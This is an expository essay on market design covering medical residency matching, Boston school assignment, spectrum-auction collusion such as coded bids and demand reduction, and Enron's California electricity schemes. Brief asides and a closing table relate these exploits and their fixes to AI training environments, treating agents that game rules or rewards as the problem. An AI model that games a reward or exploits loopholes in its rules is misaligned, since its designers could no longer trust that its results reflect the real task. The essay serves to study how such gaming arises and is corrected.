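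*The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) compares 16 clearinghouses in medicine, law and other fields. All nine that produced stable matchings were still in use, although lawyers in British Columbia had left theirs. Five of the seven unstable ones had failed, including those in Newcastle, Birmingham and Sheffield, while those in Cambridge and at the London Hospital had survived. Edinburgh is the most informative case because it abandoned a priority scheme and then succeeded with a stable one. But the markets also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish whether stability was why some clearinghouses lasted.

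### Tests with people and programs

Kagel and Roth therefore compared the algorithms in a laboratory. In each session, six people played firms and six played workers. Half of each group were "high productivity", and matching with one of them paid about $15. Matching with anyone else paid about $5, and people who stayed unmatched earned nothing. Each market had three periods. Matching in the first cost each partner $2, matching in the second cost $1, and matching in the third was free. Firms could make only one offer per period, so anyone who waited for the free period risked ending up unmatched.

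After ten such markets, a clearinghouse replaced the third period in the next fifteen. Three sessions used Newcastle's algorithm, and three used Edinburgh's stable one, deferred acceptance with firms making the offers. Both groups received the same instructions. In the five markets before the change, early matching cost the twelve participants a combined $7.34 per market in the Newcastle sessions and $8.14 in the Edinburgh sessions. In the last five markets, it cost them $6.14 per market in the Newcastle sessions and $1.74 in the Edinburgh sessions.

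Low-productivity participants mostly stopped making early matches under both algorithms, because their main worry had been getting no match. High-productivity participants also had to worry about a bad match. Newcastle's algorithm gave 14% of them a low-productivity partner, which cost them about $10, so it made sense to pay $1 or $2 to match early. Deferred acceptance gave only 3% of them a low-productivity partner.

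The Cambridge and London schemes lasted even though their algorithms could produce unstable matchings. The algorithms gave each possible pair points based on the two rankings, then chose the set of matches with the highest total. Roth suspected that the schemes survived for social reasons, since each served the graduates of a single medical school, where going around the system may have been awkward. Ünver (2001), in *Backward unraveling over time*, tested another explanation, that participants could learn to manipulate their lists until the results were nearly stable.

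Ünver replaced the people with a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection. Each strategy was a string of digits that determined when to make or accept early offers and what ranking to submit. The program played the strategies against one another, kept the best, and made new ones by splicing successful strings and changing some digits at random. It ran for 40 generations without a clearinghouse and 120 with one. By the end, markets averaged 0.73 early contracts under Newcastle's algorithm, 0.16 under Edinburgh's and 0.14 under London's when early agreements were not binding.

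In Ünver's experiment with people, reported in *On the Survival of Some Unstable Two-Sided Matching Mechanisms*, London's algorithm did no better than Newcastle's at preventing early matches over fifteen markets, and both did worse than deferred acceptance. Long computer runs, however, again favored London's. Ünver concluded that the algorithm does not explain the scheme's early success, so Roth's social explanation remains possible but untested. The ranking of the two algorithms depended on how long the participants had to learn, which matters for anyone who tests rules on learning agents.

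### Couples and the redesign

In 1952, almost all medical students were men. By the 1970s, a growing number of graduates were married to each other and wanted jobs in the same city, and many left the match to make their own arrangements. The clearinghouse had asked each couple to name a "leading member", matched that person first, and then looked for a job nearby for the other. But both jobs mattered to a couple because, as Roth puts it, "you can't be happier than your spouse". A couple might want two good jobs in Boston or, failing that, two good jobs in New York. If the algorithm gave them one good job and one bad one in Boston, they could call the New York hospitals, which might be glad to have them.

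From 1983 couples could rank pairs of jobs. This helped, but with couples there may be no stable matching. Suppose Gus and Hana are a couple who will accept jobs only if Gus gets City and Hana gets Lake. Ivo is single and prefers City to Lake. City prefers Gus to Ivo, and Lake prefers Ivo to Hana. If the couple get their jobs, Ivo has none, so Lake can replace Hana with him. Gus then withdraws from City because Hana has no job, and Ivo moves there. Now Lake is empty, so the couple return, City drops Ivo for Gus, and the cycle starts again.

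In the mid-1990s, student groups and the consumer organization Public Citizen questioned whether the match favored hospitals and whether students could gain by misreporting their preferences. The match's board hired Roth in 1995 to design a new algorithm, which he did with Elliott Peranson. In their algorithm, applicants propose to hospitals. The program places single applicants before couples, and whenever a couple's move leaves a hospital wanting an applicant it had rejected, the program goes back and repairs the instability. No theorem guaranteed that this would work, so they tested it on preference lists from past years, and it found a stable matching every time.

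Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999), also calculated how many participants could have gained by cutting their lists short. Trying every possible lie was computationally out of the question. Instead they cut every applicant's list just above the job that he or she had received, ran the match again, restored the lists of those who had not gained, and repeated this until the group stopped shrinking. They did the same for the hospitals' training programs. The results are upper limits, because some of those who remain may be profiting from other people's lies:

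| Year | Applicants submitting lists | Applicants who could gain, old algorithm | Applicants who could gain, new algorithm | Programs that could gain, old algorithm | Programs that could gain, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 12 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 22 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 16 | 2 | 23 | 36 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 18 |

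One objection is that students may already have been gaming the old system, in which case their lists would not show their real preferences. Roth and Peranson answered it by simulating markets in which they knew the real preferences. If applicants ranked every hospital in a large market, and their preferences were unrelated, most would get different jobs depending on which side proposed, creating many opportunities for manipulation. But applicants only rank places where they have interviewed, usually fewer than 15. With lists that short, those opportunities almost vanish as the market grows.

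The board chose the new algorithm in 1997 and first used it in March 1998. The dispute over which side should propose had been heated, but the choice affected only about one applicant in a thousand.

Roth concludes from this work that market design resembles engineering. Simple physics gives the shape of a suspension bridge, but the builder also has to deal with wind, water and soil. Similarly, every standard theorem about stable matching has counterexamples once couples enter the market. The designers still used the theorems to identify what could go wrong, computation to find out how often it would, and laboratory experiments to help isolate causes.

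### Boston's schools

Until 2005 Boston assigned children to public schools by a rule with the same flaw that the medical students had spotted. (This rule is unrelated to the Boston algorithm that those students proposed.) Each school first admitted children who had ranked it first, in an order based on siblings, neighborhood and a lottery. Those places were final. Schools with seats left then considered children who had ranked them second, and so on.

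If City, Lake and Hill are schools with one seat each, and their rankings in the table above are priorities, City admits Dana and Lake admits Fay in the first round. Eli has a higher priority at Lake than Fay does, but he ranked it second and it is now full, so he goes to Hill. He would have got into Lake if he had ranked it first.

Some parents understood this well. A group in the west of the city met to exchange advice, such as ranking a good but less popular school first, or following a popular first choice with a safe second one. Other families did not know they needed a strategy. The economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak, Alvin Roth and Tayfun Sönmez found that 19% of the students they studied had listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and that about 27% of these students were not assigned to a school.

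In 2005, Boston switched to student-proposing deferred acceptance, two years after Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez criticized the old rule. Ranking schools honestly became a dominant strategy for families, and since the city set the priorities, schools had no preferences to misreport. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) also covers later reforms elsewhere, including England's 2007 ban on the old rule.

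The parents' group opposed the change and asked the city to give families better advice instead. In 2008 Pathak and Sönmez showed why informed parents might want to keep the old rule. The old rule in effect gives families who plan strategically priority over honest families, except at the schools the honest families rank first. In the equilibrium that is best for the strategic families, they do at least as well as they would under deferred acceptance. But not all honest families gain from the reform. In the example, if everyone is honest, the change moves Eli up from Hill to Lake and Fay down from Lake to Hill.

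Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda pointed out in 2011 that the old rule also had an advantage. Suppose three children all prefer school A to B and B to C, each school has one seat, and a lottery breaks ties. Two children value A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, the third values them at 0.6 and 0.4, and C is worth nothing to anyone. Under deferred acceptance, each child has a one-third chance of each school, worth 0.33 on average. Under the old rule, the third child does best by ranking B first and getting it for certain, which is worth 0.4. The other two then have an even chance of A, also worth 0.4 on average, so all three are better off. A truthful rule that uses only the order of preferences cannot account for how strongly the children feel.

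Boston's reform also had an unintended effect. The city gave neighborhood children priority for half the seats at each school, but Sönmez writes that this priority was eliminated in practice from 2005 to 2013. The cause was the order in which the program filled the seats. Suppose 100 neighborhood children and 100 others apply for 100 seats. If the program fills the 50 neighborhood seats first, they go to the neighborhood children with the best lottery numbers. The remaining neighborhood children all have poor numbers, so the other 50 seats go to outsiders. Each group gets half the seats, as one would expect with no priority. If the program fills the open seats first, neighborhood children get about 75 seats.

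### Lying when honesty is safe

Some people misreport even when they have nothing to gain. In Kagel and Roth's sessions with deferred acceptance, all the mismatches came from one high-productivity firm that kept ranking some low-productivity workers above high-productivity ones, although honesty was its dominant strategy. *Experiments On Matching Markets*, by Hakimov and Kübler, surveys the laboratory work on such behavior. When people act out deferred acceptance step by step, proposers often skip their top choices and start further down their rankings.

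Some people still misreport their preferences after taking part in a real match. In 2018 Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a similar task, with money at stake, just after the students had taken part in the residency match, and 23% misreported their preferences. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found clearer evidence in admissions to psychology programs in Israel, where applicants could rank the same program with and without a scholarship. The scholarship had no conditions, yet about a fifth of applicants ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one out. Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó found the same kind of mistake in Hungarian college admissions, where it became more common when funded places became harder to get.

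Some people may misreport their preferences because they don't understand the rule, but explaining its steps better may not be enough. In a 2024 experiment by Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz, Guy Ishai and Clayton Thomas, many participants learned to work out the results of deferred acceptance correctly without realizing that they could safely report their true preferences. Other people may understand the rule and still prefer not to list a place that is likely to reject them.

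Many of these lies have no effect. Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and Yinghua He found that a noticeable share of Australian college applicants submitted lists that could never be better than an honest one, but that most of these mistakes did not change where the applicants ended up. If a school would never admit Eli, he can leave it off his list without changing his match. This is mostly harmless for a school district, but a trainer has more reason to worry, because a reward based only on the final match would not favor the honest list over the false one.

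## Spectrum auctions and two decades of rule changes, from 1990

In a spectrum auction, a government sells the right to use radio frequencies. Companies may bid against one another for months and watch each other's bids the whole time, which gives them many more chances to exploit the rules than a student who submits one list in a matching market. Governments have rewritten the rules repeatedly in response.

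Two early sales went badly because each lacked one rule. In 1990 New Zealand sold spectrum under Vickrey's second-price rule but set no reserve price, the lowest amount a seller will accept. When only one company seriously wanted a licence, it could win while paying very little. The economist John McMillan reported that one company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. In 1993 Australia sold two satellite television licences by sealed bid without requiring deposits. McAfee, in *Auction Design for the Real World*, describes how companies submitted many bids and then withdrew the high ones. A winner could keep withdrawing bids until it reached its lowest one that still beat its rivals. The price of one licence fell from A$212 million to A$117 million, and the other from A$177 million to A$77 million. McAfee attributes this to the lack of a penalty for withdrawing.

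### The American format

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning spectrum in 1994, after years of awarding it through hearings and lotteries. A licence for Chicago may be worth more to a company that also holds Detroit, so the FCC sold many licences at once in a *simultaneous ascending auction*. In each round, companies could bid on any of the licences, and the FCC then published every bid and the bidder's name. A new bid had to beat the standing high bid by a minimum increment, typically 5% to 15%. The auction ended only when a round passed without a new bid on any licence. A company that was outbid on Chicago could therefore turn to other cities, and all the companies could use their rivals' bids to judge what the spectrum might be worth.

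The obvious strategy in such an auction is to wait and see what everyone else does, but if all companies wait, nothing happens. The FCC therefore added an *activity rule*. It measured each licence by the population covered times the bandwidth, and a company's deposit gave it the right to bid on a certain number of these units, called its eligibility. Its activity in a round was the total size of the licences on which it held the high bid or made a new one. After each round, the FCC applied this formula:

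new eligibility = the smaller of (current eligibility) and (activity ÷ required percentage)

Suppose a company has an eligibility of 100 units and must be active on 60% of them to keep them all. If it is active on 48, its eligibility falls to 80 in the next round (48 ÷ 0.6), and it can never get the other 20 back. The FCC raised the percentage as an auction went on. At 95%, being active on 48 units would leave the company with an eligibility of about 51.

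Companies responded by *parking*, bidding on licences they did not want in order to keep their eligibility. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, cite David Salant, a consultant to the telephone company GTE. He reported that in one of the first auctions, GTE's team parked in the early rounds to hide which licences it valued most and keep their prices down. This was cheap because there were no minimum opening bids. The FCC later introduced minimum bids, so a company that parked risked having to buy an expensive licence it did not want. These minimums were about 8% of final prices in a 2006 auction and 10% in a 2008 one. Companies started these auctions with less spare eligibility than in earlier ones, and Bajari and Yeo consider the minimum bids a leading explanation.

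Deposits did not fully solve Australia's problem either. In the C-block auction of 1995 and 1996, which the FCC reserved for small companies, winners could pay in instalments. NextWave won 37% of the spectrum with bids of $4.2 billion and went bankrupt, but it protected some of its licences in bankruptcy court. It later sold Verizon licences in 23 markets, including New York and Boston, for $3 billion. Instalments gave winners something like an option, since they could keep a licence if its value rose and default if it fell.

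### Asking for less

A company that wants several licences can also keep prices down by asking for fewer than it wants, which economists call *demand reduction*. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, illustrate it with two bidders and two identical licences. Each bidder values a second licence as much as the first. Each bidder's value for a licence is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and each knows only its own. As the price rises from zero, both can see how many licences the other is asking for, and neither can raise its demand after cutting it. The auction stops once they are asking for no more than two licences in total, and both licences sell at that price.

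Suppose each licence is worth $60 to Anna and $40 to Ben. If both bid for two licences until the price reaches their value, Ben drops out at $40. Anna gets both for $80 and gains $40.

Now suppose that Ben cuts his demand to one licence at the start. If Anna does the same, the auction ends immediately and she gets a licence for nothing, a gain of $60. If she holds out for both, Ben will stay until the price reaches his value, which she doesn't know. If that value is x, she gains 2(60 − x) when x is below 60 and nothing otherwise, which averages $36. She could also hold out for a while and then give in. If her value is v and she plans to give in at a price of q, her expected gain is

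v − q(100 − v)/100

This is largest when q is zero, so she should give in at once.

The same reasoning applies to Ben, whatever his value. Each therefore knows the other will respond to a cut by ending the auction, so both cut immediately. The government earns nothing, and Ben gets a licence that Anna values more.

If Anna and Ben submitted sealed bids and paid the third-highest bid for each licence, this equilibrium would exist alongside one in which both bid honestly. In the open auction, each bidder can see the other cut back and respond, so only the bad equilibrium remains under Cramton and Schwartz's assumptions about what bidders infer from each other's behavior.

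### Messages in the last three digits

Bidders find it harder to divide a large number of different licences among themselves. From August 1996 to January 1997, the FCC sold 1,479 licences in an auction with 153 bidders. Each of 493 areas had three licences, in blocks called D, E and F. Companies might all gain from holding back in the bidding, but they first had to work out who would get which licences.

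An ordinary bid does not make the bidder's purpose clear. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) lists some possible reasons for bidding on a licence: the company might have wanted it all along, spotted a bargain, needed to maintain its eligibility, or meant to warn a rival away from a different licence. Some companies made their purpose clear by using the last three digits of a bid to give the number of an area, which cost almost nothing because bids ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

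US West and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was area 378. McLeod also held the high bids for licences in Waterloo and Marshalltown, Iowa. These were the main bids:

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod: $287,000 | McLeod: $56,000 |
| 58 | McLeod: $795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West: $875,000 | US West: $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod: $345,000 | |
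| 62 | McLeod: $963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West: $1,059,000 | | US West: $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod: $69,000 |

McLeod could tell from the last three digits of US West's Waterloo bid, 378, that US West had outbid it there because of Rochester. To retake Waterloo, McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than it had before. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, US West did the same thing in Marshalltown, and McLeod gave up Rochester. US West was also punishing McLeod in three other Iowa cities at the time.

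Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids for this pattern and checked the candidates by hand. They found 37 episodes, 23 in which the bidder used codes and 14 in which it retaliated with ordinary numbers. The bidder soon won the licence it wanted in 12 of the 23 cases with codes and 7 of the 14 without, so codes do not seem to have been much more effective than plain retaliation.

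Six companies signaled regularly: 21st Century, AT&T, Mercury, NorthCoast, Omnipoint and US West. Together they won 476 licences, about 40% of the spectrum by population covered. On the D and E blocks, they paid an average of $2.52 per resident, while other companies paid $4.34. On the F block, which the FCC reserved for smaller companies and where competition was stronger, the averages were almost equal, at $1.67 and $1.65. After adjusting for differences between areas, Cramton and Schwartz estimated that the six paid $3.06 and the others $4.41 on the D and E blocks, compared with $1.23 and $1.47 on the F block.

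These gaps do not show how much the government lost, since the six companies may have differed from the others in more than their signaling. Cramton and Schwartz also estimated the loss directly, by predicting what each licence won through signaling would have sold for without it. They found a total loss of only $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised over $2 billion, and more than half of the loss came from one licence in Seattle. But this method probably misses a great deal of the loss. Companies signaled where competition was fiercest, so prices there were already high, and a company that expected retaliation might not have bid at all.

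Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Department of Justice on the matter, call their evidence circumstantial. They say the apparent signals may be coincidences, and they make no claims about what anyone intended.

In November 1998 the Department of Justice sued Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century, alleging that they had used coded bids to reach agreements with rivals and that these agreements had lowered licence prices in Indianapolis, Toledo and Lubbock. The companies settled without admitting anything and accepted a ban on putting licence numbers in future bids. The trade publication RCR Wireless reported that Mercury, responding to a rival's earlier complaint, had argued that trailing numbers and retaliation were common in FCC auctions and that no FCC rule forbade them. The FCC had relied mainly on antitrust law to deter collusion, so its bidding system accepted bids that the government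 later treated as illegal.

### Fixed bids and hidden names

The FCC then made coded bids impossible. From its sixteenth auction on, companies had to choose from a fixed menu, usually of nine bids, instead of typing in an amount. The lowest was the minimum acceptable bid, and the others were 10% higher, 20% higher and so on. The FCC also limited withdrawals, and in later auctions each bidder could withdraw bids in only two rounds. Companies had used withdrawals to signal too, for example by outbidding a rival with a coded bid and then withdrawing it, to threaten the rival without raising the price.

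Cramton and Schwartz had warned that bidders would still retaliate without codes, and Bajari and Yeo give an example from 2006. T-Mobile had held the high bid for Hawaii since round 55, and Cavalier Wireless had held the high bid for Columbia, Missouri, since round 62. After Cavalier bid on Hawaii, T-Mobile retook it in round 117 and also bid on Columbia that round, for the only time in the auction. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

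The FCC had considered hiding bidders' names in that auction. It decided to publish them if there was enough competition, which it defined as total eligibility of at least three times the licences for sale. The ratio was 3.04, so it published the names. In the next large auction, in 2008, it hid the names and published only the high bid for each licence until the auction was over.

Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions under different rules:

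| | 1995–96 | 2000–01 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of bids | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Names hidden | no | no | no | yes |
| Bids at the minimum | 51.3% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.97% |
| Bids raising the bidder's own high bid | 2.04% | 0.23% | 0.08% | 0.77% |
| Cases resembling retaliation | not counted | not counted | 38 | 17 |

The jump in minimum bids after the first auction is partly due to the menu, which gave companies fewer amounts to choose from. The last row is more informative because it uses the strictest of several definitions of retaliation. For example, a company must have had no other apparent interest in the licence it used to retaliate. Cases fell from 38 in 2006 to 17 in 2008, although the number of bids more than doubled. Some of the 17 may be coincidences, since companies in 2008 could not see whom they were outbidding, and some of the 38 may be too.

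Bajari and Yeo also tested whether companies bid *straightforwardly*, meaning that they always made the minimum bid on whichever licences they wanted at current prices. A company that switches from Denver to Phoenix after the price of Phoenix has risen by more than the price of Denver fails this test. In the 1995–96 auction, some companies failed it in almost every round of the first half. In 2008, companies rarely failed it after round 33.

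The comparison has serious limits because the companies, the licences and the minimum opening bids also changed between auctions, and economic theory gives no clear way to tell collusive bids from innocent ones in auctions this complicated. Bajari and Yeo note that companies may have found less obvious ways to collude.

Several companies objected to hiding bidders' names. MetroPCS argued that small companies needed to know who else was bidding, because this reassured their lenders that a licence was worth the price. Peter Cramton, writing for AT&T, argued that secrecy would make the outcome less efficient. One reason it might, according to Marshall and Marx in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, is that the names of the high bidders suggest which technical standards will spread, and therefore where customers will be able to roam and how much handsets will cost.

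Marshall and Marx nevertheless recommend that designers consider hiding bidders' names, partly because this helps cartel members cheat one another. In many cartels, the member who wins pays the others for holding back. If the auctioneer does not reveal who is behind each registration, a member can win under a second identity and pay the others nothing. Knowing this, bidders have less reason to join a cartel. But bidders can also use extra identities to get around rules. Auctions of Russian oil and gas leases required at least two registered bidders, and many ended after a single bid. Marshall and Marx suspect that the only real bidder had often registered twice or found someone to register as its rival.

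### An offer made in ordinary prices

In October 1999 Germany auctioned ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum. Observers expected the bidding to last for days. Mannesmann opened with DM 36.36 million for each of blocks 1 to 5, DM 40 million for each of blocks 6 to 9, and DM 56 million for block 10, which was larger. A new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last, and a 10% raise on DM 36.36 million comes to almost exactly DM 40 million. In the second round, T-Mobil bid DM 40.01 million for each of blocks 1 to 5 and did not bid on the others. The auction ended when nobody bid in the third round.

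Klemperer (2000), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, treats this as tacit collusion. He quotes a T-Mobil manager who denied any agreement but said Mannesmann's first bid was "a clear offer". A fixed menu of bids might not have prevented it, because the message depended on the minimum increment, which every bidder has to know.

Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, who had advised one of the bidders, argue in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2001) that the result requires no collusion. Two smaller companies already had plenty of spectrum and dropped out early, so the model has only two bidders, Mannesmann and T-Mobil. Both value the blocks equally, and each additional block is worth less to them than the one before. Suppose each is the high bidder on five blocks. If Mannesmann outbids T-Mobil for a sixth, T-Mobil responds by outbidding Mannesmann on Mannesmann's cheapest block.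 A few more blocks may change hands, but each company ends up with five again, and Mannesmann pays more than it would have. In a slightly simplified version of the model, an immediate even split at a low price is the only equilibrium that doesn't depend on empty threats.

The activity rule, which designers had introduced to keep companies bidding, made this easier. By bidding on only five blocks, T-Mobil gave up the right to bid on more, so Mannesmann could safely stop at five as well.

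The remedy depends on whether this counts as collusion. If each company was only doing what was best for it given the other's strategy, banning agreements would not have changed the outcome, and the government needed to change the auction rules.

### Attracting bidders

Klemperer argues that economists pay too much attention to the finer points of auction theory and too little to collusion and entry, two ordinary concerns of competition policy. An ascending auction can discourage weaker companies from taking part, because a stronger rival can always top their bids.

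The sale of a Los Angeles licence in 1995 is one of his examples. Pacific Telephone had small advantages there, including a database of potential customers and a well-known brand. All the bidders were uncertain what the licence was worth, so a rival that outbid Pacific Telephone would probably have overestimated its value. Pacific Telephone hired a prominent auction theorist to give the rest of the industry seminars on this problem, known as the *winner's curse*. The licence sold for $26 per resident, compared with $31 in Chicago, although most commentators thought the Los Angeles licence was worth more.

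Klemperer's proposed correction is the *Anglo-Dutch auction*. The price rises until the number of bidders left is one more than the number of licences, and each remaining bidder then makes a final sealed offer. A weaker company has a chance at this stage because a stronger one, trying not to pay more than necessary, may bid too low to win. A company can also break a tacit deal in its sealed offer, since the others have no later round in which to punish it. The drawback is that a licence may go to a company that values it less than a losing bidder does.

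Britain planned to use this format in 2000 to sell four licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, because it already had four mobile operators and feared that nobody else would bid. When a fifth licence became available, it switched to an ascending auction. One licence now had to go to a newcomer, and because no company could win more than one, the bidders had nothing to divide among themselves. Three other countries then used roughly the same design in different circumstances. Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, describes the results:

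| 2000 auction | Licences | Bidders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, March–April | 5 | 13 | €39 billion |
| Netherlands, July | 5 | 6 | under €3 billion (forecast: almost €10 billion) |
| Italy, October | 5 | 6 | under €14 billion (forecast: over €25 billion) |
| Switzerland, November–December | 4 | 4 | €20 per resident (Britain: €650) |

The Netherlands auctioned five licences and had five existing operators. The only newcomer, Versatel, stopped bidding after one of the operators threatened to sue it for damages if it continued. In Switzerland, nine companies planned to bid, but the government allowed last-minute partnerships, and the number of bidders fell to four in the week before the auction.

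Investors also lost enthusiasm for 3G during the year, which explains some of the decline. But a week before the Swiss auction, analysts still expected it to raise €400 to €600 per resident. Klemperer was the main auction theorist advising the British government, so he is partly judging his own work, although he predicted the Dutch result.

The details of the rules also mattered. Binmore and Klemperer (2001), in *The Biggest Auction Ever*, report that the British team spent much of its time looking for loopholes in the small print and testing designs in the laboratory. They contrast this with Turkey, which sold two licences in turn and set the reserve price for the second at the price paid for the first. One company exploited this loophole to get a monopoly by bidding so much for the first licence that nobody wanted the second at that price.

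A trainer decides how many agents take part, so Klemperer's concern about entry applies less to AI training than his concern about collusion does.

### Later American auctions

In 2016 and 2017 the FCC bought spectrum back from television stations and sold it to wireless companies. It bought the spectrum in an auction with falling prices, in which stations dropped out when the offer became too low. The economists Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim, Michael Sinkinson and Peichun Wang pointed out that an owner of several stations could profit by withholding some of them to raise the price paid for the others, which is the seller's equivalent of demand reduction.

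Suppose, in a much simplified version, that the FCC needs two stations in a city and pays the same price for both. One owner values its two stations at $10 million each, and two other owners have one station each, which they value at $30 million and $60 million. If all four stations take part, the single-station owners drop out at $60 million and $30 million as the price falls. The first owner then sells both its stations for $30 million each and gains $40 million. If it withholds one station, the auction stops at $60 million. It sells the other at that price and gains $50 million, while the FCC pays $120 million in total instead of $60 million. The four economists noted that investment firms had bought up stations before the auction. This gave the firms an opportunity to withhold supply, but an owner can also have honest reasons for keeping a station on the air.

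In June 2026 the FCC held its first auction since its authority to run them lapsed in 2023. According to the FCC's *Auction 113*, 17 companies qualified, and seven of them won all 200 licences for a total of $3.57 billion after 72 rounds. The auctioneer raised the price of each licence separately while more than one company wanted it. The last company left bidding on a licence could not drop it, so companies could no longer withdraw as they had in earlier auctions.

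The procedures in the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses* (2025) also restrict information before bidding starts. Some applicants for discounts had to disclose agreements to share any spectrum they won. Because these disclosures would show which licences an applicant was interested in, the FCC kept them secret until the auction was over and told applicants not to discuss them with others.

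### Four kinds of correction

The corrections in these auctions fall into four kinds, each of which changes a different part of the game:

| Correction | In spectrum auctions | Weakness | In a training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the action | Fixed menus of bids | Companies retaliated with the bids that remained | Delete a command or close a loophole |
| Make the action costly | Activity rules, minimum opening bids, penalties for withdrawing | Companies looked for a cheaper way, such as parking | Add a penalty to the reward |
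| Hide the information | Anonymous bidding | Honest bidders also lose information | Restrict what agents observe |
| Change the format | A final sealed round | The licence may go to the wrong company | Train the agents in a different game |

Removing an action is the most precise correction, but it works only if the designer removes every action that serves the same purpose. Coded bids and plain retaliation had succeeded about equally often, so the FCC had little reason to expect fixed menus to end retaliation. Hiding bidders' names made both harder, because a company cannot easily punish a rival it cannot identify. Hiding names would not have prevented demand reduction in the example with Anna and Ben, because neither has to know who the other is, only that the other has stopped asking for a second licence.

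## Electricity markets and the general ban on manipulation, 2000 to 2013

The FCC could study a spectrum auction after it ended and change the rules before the next one. Electricity auctions run every day, so a successful strategy can keep earning money while the people in charge are still working out what happened. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees most of these markets in the United States. After California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, Congress gave FERC the power to punish manipulation in general, including strategies that no specific rule forbids.

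### One commodity, many prices

Electricity is hard to store, so supply has to match consumption at every moment. In a wholesale auction, power plants offer energy for a particular hour, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Suppose a city needs 200 megawatts (MW) for an hour, and three plants offer 100 MW each at $20, $30 and $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The operator accepts the first two offers and pays both plants $30 per MWh. A plant too small to affect that price does best by offering its energy at cost.

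Electricity markets need more than one auction. Some plants take hours to start, so companies trade most energy a day ahead, then correct errors in a second market on the day. When a power line reaches capacity, energy is worth more at one end than at the other. The operator also pays some plants to stand by in case others fail. Each of these products has its own price, and a company can accept a loss on one if its bid triggers a larger payment for another.

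In California, the Power Exchange held the day-ahead auction. The California Independent System Operator (ISO), which ran most of the grid, managed congestion and balanced supply and demand on the day. The ISO capped the price in its market, and even buyers exploited the difference between the two markets. FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), a staff report on the crisis, gives an example from August 26, 2000. The utility PG&E expected its customers to need 9,060 MW between noon and 1 p.m. It should have bought all of it through the Power Exchange, but it bought only 3,813 MW there, at $249, and left the rest to the ISO. This kept the day-ahead price down, but the ISO had designed its market to supply less than 5% of demand.

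Enron, an energy trading company, responded by reporting customers who did not exist to deliver extra energy to the ISO's market. One generating company told FERC that the ISO had helped it do the same by creating an artificial delivery point. FERC's staff concluded that both the utilities and the traders had submitted false schedules.

### Sending electricity in a circle

Another of Enron's strategies, called Death Star, exploited the system for relieving congestion. When companies scheduled more energy over a line than it could carry, the ISO charged those using it in the crowded direction and paid those who scheduled energy the other way. Suppose the lines from north to south are full, and the ISO pays $20 for each MWh going north. The strategy then works as follows:

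1. Enron schedules 100 MW into California from Arizona and out again to Oregon. In the ISO's records, this energy flows north, against the congestion.
2. Enron schedules the same 100 MW from Oregon back to Arizona over lines that the ISO does not control. Suppose this costs $5 per MWh.
3. Each hour, Enron receives $2,000 from the ISO, pays $500 for the outside lines and keeps $1,500.

The schedule starts and ends in the same place, so no plant produces energy for it and no customer receives any. The ISO could see only the half of the circle that crossed its own grid. Enron's lawyers wrote in a December 2000 memo, quoted in AccessWDUN's *Enron manipulated power prices in California, memo shows* (2002), that the company got paid without moving any energy.

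California ISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) identified about $2.8 million in payments to Enron that may have come from circular schedules, including $484,000 on the routes in the memos. By the same test, another trader, Coral Power, received $3.9 million. The figures are rough because the ISO usually lacked the information to tell a circular schedule from a real delivery. The ISO also noted that circular schedules could lower other companies' congestion charges. But actual power flows often differed from the schedules, and in an emergency an operator could not cut a circular schedule's import without also cutting its export, which was supposed to relieve a different line.

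A specific rule stopped one related strategy. In June and July 2000, Enron earned $54,000 by scheduling exports against the congestion, collecting the payment and then canceling the exports. The ISO banned this on July 21 and found no later cases. But the payments Enron received for possible circular schedules, which exploited the same system, rose from $84,000 in 1999 to $1.0 million in 2000 and $1.7 million in 2001.

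Enron's strategies were only part of the crisis. FERC's *Western Energy Crisis Settlements* also lists drought, inadequate infrastructure and flawed market design, and neither FERC's staff nor the ISO found evidence that the strategies caused the blackouts.

### The ban of 2005

California's market rules had included a general clause against "gaming" since 1998. It prohibited taking unfair advantage of the rules in ways that harmed consumers and efficiency, but named no particular strategy. FERC's staff argued that the clause had put traders on notice, and one of Enron's memos listed the clause.

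Many companies replied that they had only bought energy where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive. In some cases FERC's staff agreed that this was rational business under badly matched rules. In other cases, whether the trading was legitimate depended on facts that did not appear in the trades. For example, the ISO's rules allowed a company to sell standby capacity a day ahead and buy it back more cheaply an hour ahead. This was legitimate only if the company had a plant standing by. Enron, which called the strategy Get Shorty, falsely offered capacity it did not have.

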